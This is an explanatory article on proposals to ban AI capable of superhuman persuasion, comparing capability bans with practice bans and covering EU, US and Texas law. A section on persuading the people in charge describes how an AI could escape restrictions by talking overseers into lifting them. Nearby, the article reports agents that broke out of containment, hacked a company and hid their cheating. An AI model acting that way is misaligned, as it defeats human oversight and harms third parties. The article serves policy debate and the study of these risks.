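# Banning AI systems capable of superhuman persuasion: definitions, feasibility and free-speech objections

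## What a ban on highly persuasive AI would forbid

A conversation with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change a person's mind about a policy, a purchase or a charity. Some people who work on AI policy want governments to prohibit systems that do this better than any human can. That could mean forbidding companies to build such a system, forbidding them only to release it, or forbidding only particular uses of it, such as deceiving voters. Which of these someone has in mind depends partly on what they mean by persuasion and on whether they object to its strength or to its methods.

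### Where the worry came from

Burtell and Woodside (2023) gave an early and full statement of the worry about highly persuasive AI in *Artificial Influence*. They noted that much already depends on persuasion: advertisers alone spent more than $700 billion in 2021, and candidates use it to win elections. They argued that a machine might persuade better than a person for several reasons. A system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, much as a politician might choose among drafts from a team of speechwriters. It does not tire or lose patience, and it can check in with someone every day, whereas a doctor might see the same patient every few months. They also saw weaknesses, since a chatbot has no face or body language to inspire trust, and people often distrust new technology.

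One concern is that AI systems could become more persuasive than 99% of humans and spread without regulation. People's beliefs might then come to depend on the few who run the systems, or drift toward whatever makes the believers more predictable or profitable as customers. False beliefs might also spread more easily, because a machine could quickly produce a story to explain away each inconsistency.

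Seven months later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, brought the idea to a far larger audience. He wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, dated 25 October 2023 (still the evening of the 24th in the United States), with 3.7 million views. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported the same words the following week. Part of the prediction has since come true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems now out-persuade human experts in typed conversation.

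Altman's concern has shifted somewhat. In the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI that persuades people by accident than about AI that tries to take over. Burtell and Woodside had already described a small case of accidental persuasion. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer assigned to check whether the company's language model LaMDA used discriminatory language, became convinced that the model was sentient, though nobody at Google had intended it to persuade him of that.

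### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion here means any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them, such as urging a friend to see a film. The word "attempt" fits awkwardly with the Lemoine case, where it is hard to say who was attempting anything, so Burtell and Woodside drop the requirement of intent and count any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. A legislator would have to choose between these definitions, since a law that requires intent would miss accidental persuasion.

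Rational persuasion uses facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. A doctor who shows a smoker the figures on lung cancer and answers questions about them is persuading rationally. Manipulation works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. A parent who sighs on the phone until an adult son feels too guilty to spend the holiday elsewhere is manipulating him, even if every word is true.

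Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have turned this contrast into a definition for AI. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines both rationally persuasive and manipulative output as likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive output does this through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does it by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and it must also be likely to damage the person's decision-making. A message that plays on a bias but leaves the quality and independence of the decision intact would therefore not count as manipulative.

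Three other forms of influence lie close by:

- **Deception** is the kind of manipulation that deliberately plants a false belief. A shop assistant who claims that one coat remains, with fifty in the stockroom, deceives. The sighing parent need not.
- **Coercion** restricts a person's options and leaves their reasoning alone. A robber with a knife does not try to convince anyone that handing over a wallet is wise. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, describes the usual scheme in medical ethics, which puts argument at one end, irresistible threats at the other, and calls everything in between manipulation.
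- **Nudging** changes how a choice is laid out, while every option stays open. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level nudges customers without saying a word to them.

Nudging is the hardest of these to distinguish from manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. The surgeon has to choose one description, or at least put one first, and philosophers disagree about whether deliberately choosing the more effective wording is manipulative. A chatbot faces the same choice whenever it sets out someone's options.

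Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is in general. Some define it as influence that gets around a person's reason, often because it is hidden. But nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and everyone notices a teenager nagging for a new phone. Others define it as trickery, which covers a shop assistant who tricks a customer but not peer pressure. Defining it as pressure has the opposite problem, since a con artist may apply none. Joining the definitions with an "or" covers the examples but doesn't explain what they have in common. That gap is a bigger problem in a statute than in a seminar, because a company needs to know beforehand whether its product is legal.

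Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. Rational persuasion can do harm too. Someone with good arguments for a nutritious meal may persuade a parent to serve it to a child who, unknown to both, is allergic to an ingredient. So a rule against manipulation would not catch all harmful persuasion.

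Superhuman persuasion, by contrast, means persuasive ability above a stated human standard, whatever the means used. People dispute what the standard should be. An average member of the public would be a low standard and a professional campaigner a higher one, while Burtell and Woodside use 99% of humans. A system could meet any of these standards using only accurate facts, and one that constantly manipulates people could still be bad at persuading them.

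### How a persuasion experiment works

Claims about persuasive ability rest mostly on one kind of experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation. Some talked with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them to agree with the statement. The control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political subject. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, over six exchanges. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statement again.

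The control group is there because ratings also change for reasons other than persuasion. When asked a second time, people reconsider or use the scale a little differently. Random assignment makes these changes about equal in both groups, so the researchers can subtract them.

In a hypothetical example, six people rate the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre." Three then talk with a persuasive chatbot, and the other three have a neutral chat.

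| | Ratings before | Average before | Ratings after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 20, 45, 70 | 45 | 35, 55, 75 | 55 |
| Neutral conversation (control) | 20, 45, 70 | 45 | 21, 47, 73 | 47 |

The first group rose by 10 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the persuasive effect is the difference, 8 percentage points. This doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. One of the three people in the persuaded group crossed the midpoint of the scale, from 45 to 55, while the person who moved furthest, from 20 to 35, still disagrees with the charge. A real study needs hundreds or thousands of people, because with only six, one odd answer could produce or erase the whole effect.

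The size of a measured persuasive effect depends on what the control group does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had its control group read information cards that the researchers had chosen to favour one side, so it measured what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what a conversation adds to no persuasion at all, which will usually be more. An effect of 8 percentage points therefore means something different in each study, and a law that set a limit in percentage points would also have to specify the control group.

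The ratings also cannot show how the persuader changed people's views, since a shift of 8 points could come from good evidence or from a guilt trip. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure separately how often the model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) and how far people change as a result (efficacy). They also gave participants the chance to act on their final view, in one task by committing money.

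### Where a law could take hold

An AI system passes through several hands before it persuades anyone, and a law could intervene at different points along the way.

The earliest point at which a ban could apply is training. A law at this point would forbid developers from making a system with the prohibited ability, even if they never released it. A law on release would let developers build and study such a system but not offer it to the public, so they would still have the system themselves. Burtell and Woodside considered a version of this in which only a few governments or companies, thought to be responsible, could keep powerful persuasive systems. They doubted that countries would trust one another in that role.

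A law could instead permit the system but restrict how people use it. It might forbid particular uses, such as having it pose as a human friend to sell insurance. Or it might protect certain people, such as children or those in severe debt, from approaches that remain legal to use on everyone else.

These options fall into two broad types. A capability ban forbids building or releasing a system because of what it can do, while a practice ban forbids a way of designing or using a system, whatever its ability. Suppose one chatbot shifts people's views by 15 points using only accurate facts, and another shifts them by one point by telling lonely pensioners lies about their families. A capability ban with a limit of 10 points would outlaw only the first chatbot, and a practice ban on deception would outlaw only the second.

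Real texts of both types exist, though the clearest capability ban concerns something other than persuasion. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 US bill by Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone to "develop or deploy" systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A company would break the law by making such a system, even if the system never harmed anyone. A capability ban on persuasion would have the same form but define a narrower ability.

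The European Union has a practice ban in force. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, where these distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). The wording on vulnerabilities, which appears in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system that exploits them. A practice ban can therefore keep a product off the market because of how it works on people, before anyone misuses it. Unlike a capability ban, it never prohibits a system for its persuasive strength alone.

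Hardly anyone defends a ban on all AI persuasion. Burtell and Woodside pointed out that nearly anything might persuade somebody of something. For example, the Thai government supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that diners will think better of Thailand. A ban that broad would either cover a large share of all AI or leave many loopholes. The current debate is among three narrower positions.

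Supporters of a capability ban want to keep systems with superhuman persuasive ability from the public. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records that some experts proposed this at a December 2025 meeting, without full consensus. A stricter version of the ban would also forbid anyone to build such systems. Supporters of a practice ban would allow the ability but prohibit manipulation, though they disagree about where to set the legal threshold. Opponents of any new ban argue that persuasion is protected speech and often does people good, so a government should not outlaw it just because a machine has become good at it.

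## The case for prohibiting systems with superhuman persuasive ability

### The Athens Roundtable proposal

One proposal for a capability ban came out of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a conference that met in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI uses and abilities governments should never permit. The experts included people from national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies.

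The Future Society reports that participants proposed banning the deployment of systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities "enabled by behavioral targeting or psychological ...". Behavioural targeting means choosing what to say to someone from records of what they have done, such as their purchases. Psychological profiling means working out their personality or weak points. The ban was meant to prevent unhealthy attachments to chatbots, worsening mental health across society, and rapid changes in what whole populations believe.

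Participants also suggested a test under which companies could not release a system shown to be capable of changing beliefs, or making people fall in love with it, so widely that many users' autonomy was at risk. Despite the word "superhuman" in the proposal, this test does not compare systems with humans. It might therefore block a companion chatbot that most of its users fall in love with, even if an average salesperson is better at changing minds, and allow a system that out-argues every human expert, provided its users stay free to weigh what it tells them.

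Participants treated secret loyalty as a key mark of unacceptable persuasion. A system has a secret loyalty if it is covertly designed to serve its provider, or the business that deploys it, rather than the user. For example, a bank's chatbot might be presented as a neutral adviser but steer customers towards whichever loan earns the bank most. A practice ban could cover this too, because the chatbot's secret loyalty is wrong however well or badly it persuades.

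It is hard to tell how much support the proposal had. The Future Society says the proposals gathered notable support but "do not represent full consensus among participants". The session ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the supporters came from companies, governments or campaign groups.

The participants acknowledged several obstacles. People disagree about how much manipulation is enough to matter in law, and it is difficult to prove that a particular system caused a particular psychological harm. Strict limits meant to protect children could deprive them of good tutoring and infringe their freedom of expression. Companies might lobby against a ban or threaten to leave countries that adopt one, and governments might then compete to be lenient.

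Five arguments support a ban of this kind. If they succeed, some would justify much more than the participants proposed, and others would justify something different.

### Unequal power

One argument concerns who would win contests of persuasion:

1. People settle elections, lawsuits and many business deals partly by persuasion.
2. A system with superhuman persuasive ability would beat any human opponent in such a contest.
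3. Only a few companies and governments will control the best systems.
4. So those few will tend to win, whether or not they are right.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuade experts in typed conversation, which gives some support to the claim that AI can beat human opponents. The owner of such a system would not need to reach millions of people. The Athens participants worried that decision-makers would be targeted, as well as large populations, and a company that wants a merger approved may need to convince only a handful of officials.

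The best reply is that competition would cancel the advantage. If two candidates have equally good systems, neither gains much, just as neither gains much when both hire good speechwriters. On this view the danger comes from unequal access, and a ban on release would make access more unequal because the developer would still have the system but its critics couldn't use it.

Supporters of a ban can point out that equal access to a persuasive system does not protect candidates if the system is secretly designed to favor one of them. Suppose both candidates rely on the same company's system, and the company wants one of them to win. It could have the system write slightly weaker speeches for the other, and neither candidate would notice. An independent audit for hidden loyalties might protect against this, though, without limiting persuasive ability.

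If the worry is about a few powerful owners, the best remedy is a ban on building the systems or strict rules about who may hold one. The Athens proposal includes neither, because it restricts only deployment.

### Influence that users cannot detect

People protect themselves from persuasion partly by noticing it. A customer who hears a car dealer praise a car discounts the praise because the dealer earns a commission. Supporters of a ban argue that this defence fails against a system that has detailed information about its user and conceals its attempts to persuade. If users cannot detect the influence, warnings and education will not protect them, and the government has to act on their behalf.

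The Athens participants described a form of hidden influence in which a system withholds information from certain users. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot to compare two pension funds. The chatbot describes three real advantages of one fund but omits its high fee, because her earlier questions suggest that she won't think to ask. Everything it tells her is true, and she has no way to notice the omission because she cannot see the conversation in which a more suspicious customer learned about the fee. Children are even more vulnerable because their judgement is still developing.

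Other people could detect it, however. A regulator could open a thousand accounts with different invented histories, ask the same question from each and compare the answers. The Athens participants recommended independent audits and monitoring after release. Leaving out the fee is also a method of persuasion that a mediocre system could use as easily as a brilliant one, so the example supports a rule against the method.

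To justify a ban on the ability itself, supporters must also argue that people cannot resist a sufficiently skilled persuader even when they know what it is doing. This may be true, but it is easy to confuse with being persuaded by good evidence, which is harmless. A patient who accepts a doctor's evidence because they cannot answer it has not lost any freedom. Supporters would have to show that people stop weighing reasons at all above some level of skill, and a large persuasive effect would not be enough to show this.

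### Belief changes that are hard to undo

Supporters of a ban want governments to act before a system is released. A government can order a company to withdraw a chatbot within a day, but it cannot reverse the beliefs the chatbot has already spread. People teach their beliefs to their children and choose friends and careers that fit them.

Mistakes involving mass persuasion are also hard to correct because they can affect the judgement of the people who would have to correct them. After a chemical spill, voters can still see that something went wrong and demand stricter rules. But if a chatbot has convinced most voters that it is trustworthy, they may reject any proposal to restrict it, whether or not it deserves their trust.

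Unequal power could also be worse if it became irreversible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists mechanisms that concentrate power, mechanisms that lock in values and "epistemic disruption" as separate challenges of very rapid AI progress. Superhuman persuasion might connect all three, since a leader who won power with the help of a persuasive system could keep using the system to discourage opposition.

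Supporters can argue that a needless ban would be easier to correct than a mistaken decision to permit these systems. A government can repeal a ban, but it may never be able to reverse the change if the systems alter a whole society's beliefs for the worse.

A needless ban can also do permanent harm. For example, a smoker whom a chatbot would have persuaded to quit may die before the ban is repealed. Public opinion also shifts back quite often, especially when someone is arguing for the other side, and it is uncertain how long the effects of a conversation with an AI system last. The argument for a ban is therefore most convincing where one system, or several with the same hidden loyalty, reaches most of a population, and weaker where many rival systems push people in different directions.

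### Waiting for proof

Suppose a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot every night for two years and gradually stops seeing his friends. No single conversation caused this, and a court would struggle to separate the chatbot's influence from trouble at school or at home. Another teenager might use the same chatbot just as much and be fine. Several Athens participants argued that governments may never address such harms if they accept the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before acting. A law based on persuasive ability would avoid this problem, because researchers can measure ability in an experiment before a system is released.

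But if nobody can prove that a system harmed people, supporters can't show that a ban protected them. Similar reasoning could have justified a ban on television, whose effects also build up slowly and vary from viewer to viewer. Supporters can reply that they have measurements of AI's persuasive effect, not just a vague suspicion. Those measurements show that a system can change minds, but not whether the people it persuades end up worse off.

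The participants suggested that companies should have to prove products aimed at children safe before selling them, under standards as strict as those for medicines. This would deal with the problem of delayed evidence, but it does not lead naturally to a ban on strong persuaders. Regulators approve a medicine partly because it has a strong effect on the illness, whereas a ban on superhuman persuasion would keep a product off the market because its effect was strong, even if it did people good.

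The participants' recommendations are also in tension. They considered pre-release tests insufficient, because harm accumulates over many interactions and models can change after release. Yet a ban on releasing certain systems depends on such tests to identify them. A government could release a system gradually and watch for harm, but this would expose some people to the changes that supporters regard as hard to undo.

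### Persuading the people in charge

Another argument has to do with control of the AI system itself:

1. Control over an AI system depends in the end on people who can refuse it access, correct it or switch it off.
2. A system with superhuman persuasive ability could change those people's minds.
3. So it could escape its restrictions without breaking any technical barrier.

The Athens participants raised this possibility while discussing how to keep AI systems away from money and computing equipment. A system without access to these might persuade a human to obtain them for it. For instance, it might convince an engineer on a night shift that a hospital will lose its records unless he lifts a network restriction at once. The case of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, shows that talking with a model can mislead even an employee whose job is to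 test it, although Google stayed in control of the model throughout.

This argument assumes the system pursues something its overseers would refuse. Even if it does, they can take precautions. Banks often require two people to approve a large transfer, so a fraudster who fools one employee gets nothing. An AI company could require a second approval from someone who never talks to the system and sees only a written request. This would make persuasion harder, although a persuaded colleague could still write a convincing request.

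AI systems have also escaped restrictions without persuading anyone. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that Sanders cited when he announced his bill against superintelligence. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of containment, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. A limit on persuasive ability would not have stopped them. Supporters of such a limit can fairly answer that a danger with two causes justifies action on both, and that human overseers will matter more as technical barriers improve.

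If this argument succeeds, it supports a ban on building such systems, or at least rules about who inside a company may talk to one and what those people may approve. A ban on release would be the wrong remedy, because a company's own staff work with a new system long before the public does and would still be exposed to it.

### The wider campaign for red lines

The Athens proposal grew out of a broader campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which The Future Society helped launch in September 2025. The campaign asked governments to agree on enforceable limits to the most dangerous uses, abilities and behaviours of AI. Participants in the Athens session then tried to define those limits, and listed large-scale manipulation alongside chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

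Unlike most of the others on that list, persuasion is something teachers and doctors do every day for good reasons. It also lacks their legal foundations. Participants thought that rules on AI and weapons of mass destruction could build on existing treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they saw as an unusual advantage. For red lines in general, they mostly favoured gradual steps through government purchasing and existing law over waiting for a new treaty. Many also warned that the limits would be symbolic unless someone could check that companies were obeying them.

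### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Some legislators want to go further and ban superintelligence itself. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom have this aim. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026.

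The bill described in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) would ban AI systems that rival people across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary counts overthrowing or undermining the US government as a form of disempowerment. The ban might therefore cover a system that could persuade a large part of the population to stop supporting its government, although the summary doesn't mention persuasion.

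The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Accounts of the bill in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and in the magazine Reason identify five of the six:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
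- hacking into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Neither persuasion nor manipulation in general is among these five traits. Deception comes closest, since it is one kind of manipulation. The trait is a capacity to deceive, so a system that changed minds better than any human using only true statements and sound reasons would not have shown it. A much weaker chatbot might have it, because almost any chatbot can write a believable lie when asked. Most superhuman persuaders could presumably lie well too, so the bill, taken literally, would ban them along with a great many ordinary systems.

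Del Schlangen made a similar objection to the whole bill in Reason in November 2026. He argued that it appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. He also pointed out that the sponsors, in their own press release, credited current models with two of the traits, the ability to hack into computers and to automate AI research. By the sponsors' own description, then, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. The criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

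The sponsors defended early action when they introduced the bill. Sanders compared AI development to driving towards a cliff, where the sensible response is to brake. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. He also argued, Roll Call reported, that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. The sponsors' summary compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which apply even if no weapon is detonated.

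The sponsors are right that governments often prohibit dangerous things before they cause harm. Schlangen's point about current systems is harder to answer, because a precautionary law should still distinguish dangerous systems from ordinary ones. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also poor, because a private company has no good use for a nuclear weapon but could use a very persuasive system to help people take their medicine.

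Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), but it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. A bill confined to that subject would leave out deception, the part of the current bill closest to persuasion.

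## The case for prohibiting manipulative practices instead

The law does not usually limit how persuasive a salesperson may be, but it punishes one who lies about a used car's mileage. Supporters of a practice ban want to treat AI the same way. They think it is wrong to change people's minds by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, but fine to persuade them with good evidence, however often that works.

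A ban on manipulative practices would require changes that companies can make without spoiling the product. If a regulator objects that a chatbot invents deadlines to hurry customers, the developer can remove the deadlines, whereas making the chatbot less persuasive overall may require making it worse at explaining things.

People manipulate one another all the time, often legally, so supporters need a reason to single out AI. Cohen (2023) argues in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning can find one person's particular weaknesses and tailor an appeal to them, and can do so for millions of people at once. Tricks that shops use on everyone tend to become common knowledge. Many shoppers know why prices end in 99 because journalists have written about it, but journalists are much less likely to notice a sales pitch that only one customer sees.

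Cohen also argues that, with rare exceptions, manipulation is wrong even when it benefits the person, because it takes away their chance to reflect on what the manipulator wants. If that is right, lawmakers should forbid manipulation whether or not it does any further harm, though the European Union has not gone that far.

### What the EU prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits harmful manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits the harmful exploitation of vulnerable people. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets both. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A regulator must establish all the elements of Article 5(1)(a), and a plausible causal link between them, to find a violation.

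The system must use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, like a picture flashed too quickly to notice. The Commission also counts misdirection as subliminal, where a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically through biases or emotional weak points. The Act can cover them even when the person notices them but can't resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. An ordinary factual mistake by a chatbot usually won't count, provided the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive fields such as health and elections.

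The technique must also have the purpose or effect of distorting behaviour. Because the effect is enough, the ban can apply even when nobody intended any manipulation. A system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from people rating manipulative answers highly. The Commission imagines a wellness chatbot that urges users to exercise hard without rest or water. If some users will foreseeably follow the advice and have heart attacks, the ban applies even though the company only wanted to keep them healthy. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken proper precautions.

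A technique distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An informed decision requires knowing the available options and their risks and benefits. Here the Commission borrows from consumer law, under which a regulator need only show that the technique was likely to have this effect on an average member of the targeted group, not that anyone's behaviour changed. Where a system tailors its approach so closely to individuals that an average is of little use, the regulator can consider the particular person instead.

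Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Encouraging someone to commit suicide clearly meets this requirement, while causing bruises normally doesn't. The requirement can exempt techniques that look like plain manipulation. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort, though on Cohen's view using those techniques could still be wrong.

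Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It does not require separate proof that the system impaired an informed decision, since these people may already be less able to make one. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards a child for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans.

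Neither prohibition covers what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it must be open about its aims, give accurate information and leave people able to evaluate what they hear. Ordinary advertising is not in itself manipulative.

### A shopping assistant with sponsors

Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that presents itself as a neutral adviser. A customer asks it for a quiet washing machine. The chatbot recommends a €480 model whose manufacturer pays the shop a commission, and does not mention the commission or a quieter model for €390. The customer buys the recommended model.

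| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | Does the case meet it? |
|---|---|
| Technique | Probably. The chatbot poses as neutral and steers attention away from the better machine. |
| Purpose or effect | Yes, if the shop designed the chatbot to favour sponsors. If the chatbot learned to do so by itself, the effect can be enough. |
| Distorted behaviour | Yes, if the customer would otherwise have bought the cheaper machine. |
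| Impaired decision | Probably. The customer knew about neither the payment nor the best alternative. |
| Significant harm | Almost certainly not. The customer lost €90. |

The shop has therefore probably not broken Article 5. Its position would be much the same if it did this to a million customers and took €90 million from them. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also expects a significant effect on each individual.

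The result changes if the customer has more to lose. If a woman's questions reveal that she is deep in debt, and the assistant plays on her fear of eviction to sell her a €4,000 loan on ruinous terms, the assistant would probably be illegal. The Commission accepts that heavy debt can make someone vulnerable under Article 5(1)(b), and her loss could be significant. But if the shop had marked the washing machine as sponsored and shown the alternatives, its persuasion would have been lawful.

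Other EU laws may protect the man who lost €90. Consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to use "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure people into choices they don't want. It also requires the largest services to assess the risks their advertising and recommendation systems create. In August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services that face stricter rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Supporters of the AI Act can so fairly present Article 5 as a backstop for the worst cases.

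### Enforcement by late 2026

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to read the prohibitions narrowly.

Regulators could not impose them for the first 18 months, until the enforcement rules took effect on 2 August 2026. From that date, the Commission's AI Office could demand documents, obtain access to models and order companies to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The makers of the most advanced general-purpose models also have a separate duty to address risks that include harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

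National regulators, who do much of the enforcement of Article 5, were slow to get ready. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the Act's first test in October. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. Because this test did not concern persuasion, the Commission's own examples remain the main guide to how much harm counts as significant in a case of manipulation.

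### Texas

Texas has a much narrower ban, in force since 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in a section headed "Manipulation of human behavior", prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

Despite its heading, this section of the Texas law does not mention any manipulative technique. A developer who deliberately built a chatbot to encourage tax evasion would break the law even if the chatbot used only calm and accurate arguments. The section would not cover a chatbot that lied to sell washing machines. The bill originally had another section, on manipulation that circumvents "informed decision-making", which would have barred the intentional use of deceptive trade practices, but the final law leaves it out.

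Requiring intent makes the law easier to follow, but it excuses a developer whose chatbot learned by itself to encourage self-harm, which may be the more likely case. Enforcement is also gentler than in Europe. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. If a court finds that the company could not have fixed it, the penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 per violation, a small amount for a large AI company.

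### Rules for AI companions

Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, have prompted more specific rules. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and relationships. The draft would bar providers from manipulating users emotionally or setting emotional traps that lead them into unreasonable decisions. Providers would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

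California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, relies more on reminders. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must say at least every three hours that it is an AI and suggest a break. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that the law lets people sue companies directly, whereas in Texas they would have to wait for a regulator to act. New York and Connecticut also have laws on companion chatbots.

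Older laws also apply to AI companions. Mills reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms, and Italy fined Replika €5 million under data protection law.

The EU may soon regulate the design of these products more directly. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. Providers of companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover general chatbots. Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for harm that takes a long time to appear.

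California's reminders avoid that difficulty, because a regulator can easily check whether a message appears every three hours. They also achieve less, because a chatbot could remind a lonely 15-year-old to take a break and then tell him how much it will miss him.

### Subliminal advertising

The EU banned subliminal advertising long before the AI Act. Its audiovisual law forbids subliminal techniques in television and video advertisements, and the Commission hopes the AI Act will support that law by preventing harmful AI-driven advertisements, as Radel-Cormann notes. The older ban has no threshold of significant harm, so an advertiser cannot defend a subliminal message by showing that it did little harm.

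This simple rule works because a hidden image is easy to describe and advertisers have no honest need for one. Few conversational techniques meet both conditions. A chatbot might manipulate someone with praise, repetition or fear, but a good teacher praises pupils and repeats things, and a doctor may have good reason to frighten a patient who ignores chest pains. A law that banned such techniques outright would ban a great deal of decent conversation, which is the main reason Article 5 has a longer list of elements.

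### Consent to medical research

Lawmakers can avoid defining manipulation by banning persuasive AI from a particular setting. In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, Bard proposes such a ban for medical research in the United States. Researchers could not use persuasive AI to get people's consent to join a study until more is known about how to reduce the risk.

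Research recruitment is a good candidate for a strict rule against manipulation. A doctor who recommends a treatment is supposed to act in the patient's interest, but researchers run a study to obtain information, and it may not benefit the participants. US rules therefore already forbid undue influence over the decision to join, and participants cannot waive this protection. Drug companies also have a strong motive to pressure people into joining, because finding enough participants is often the slowest part of developing a drug.

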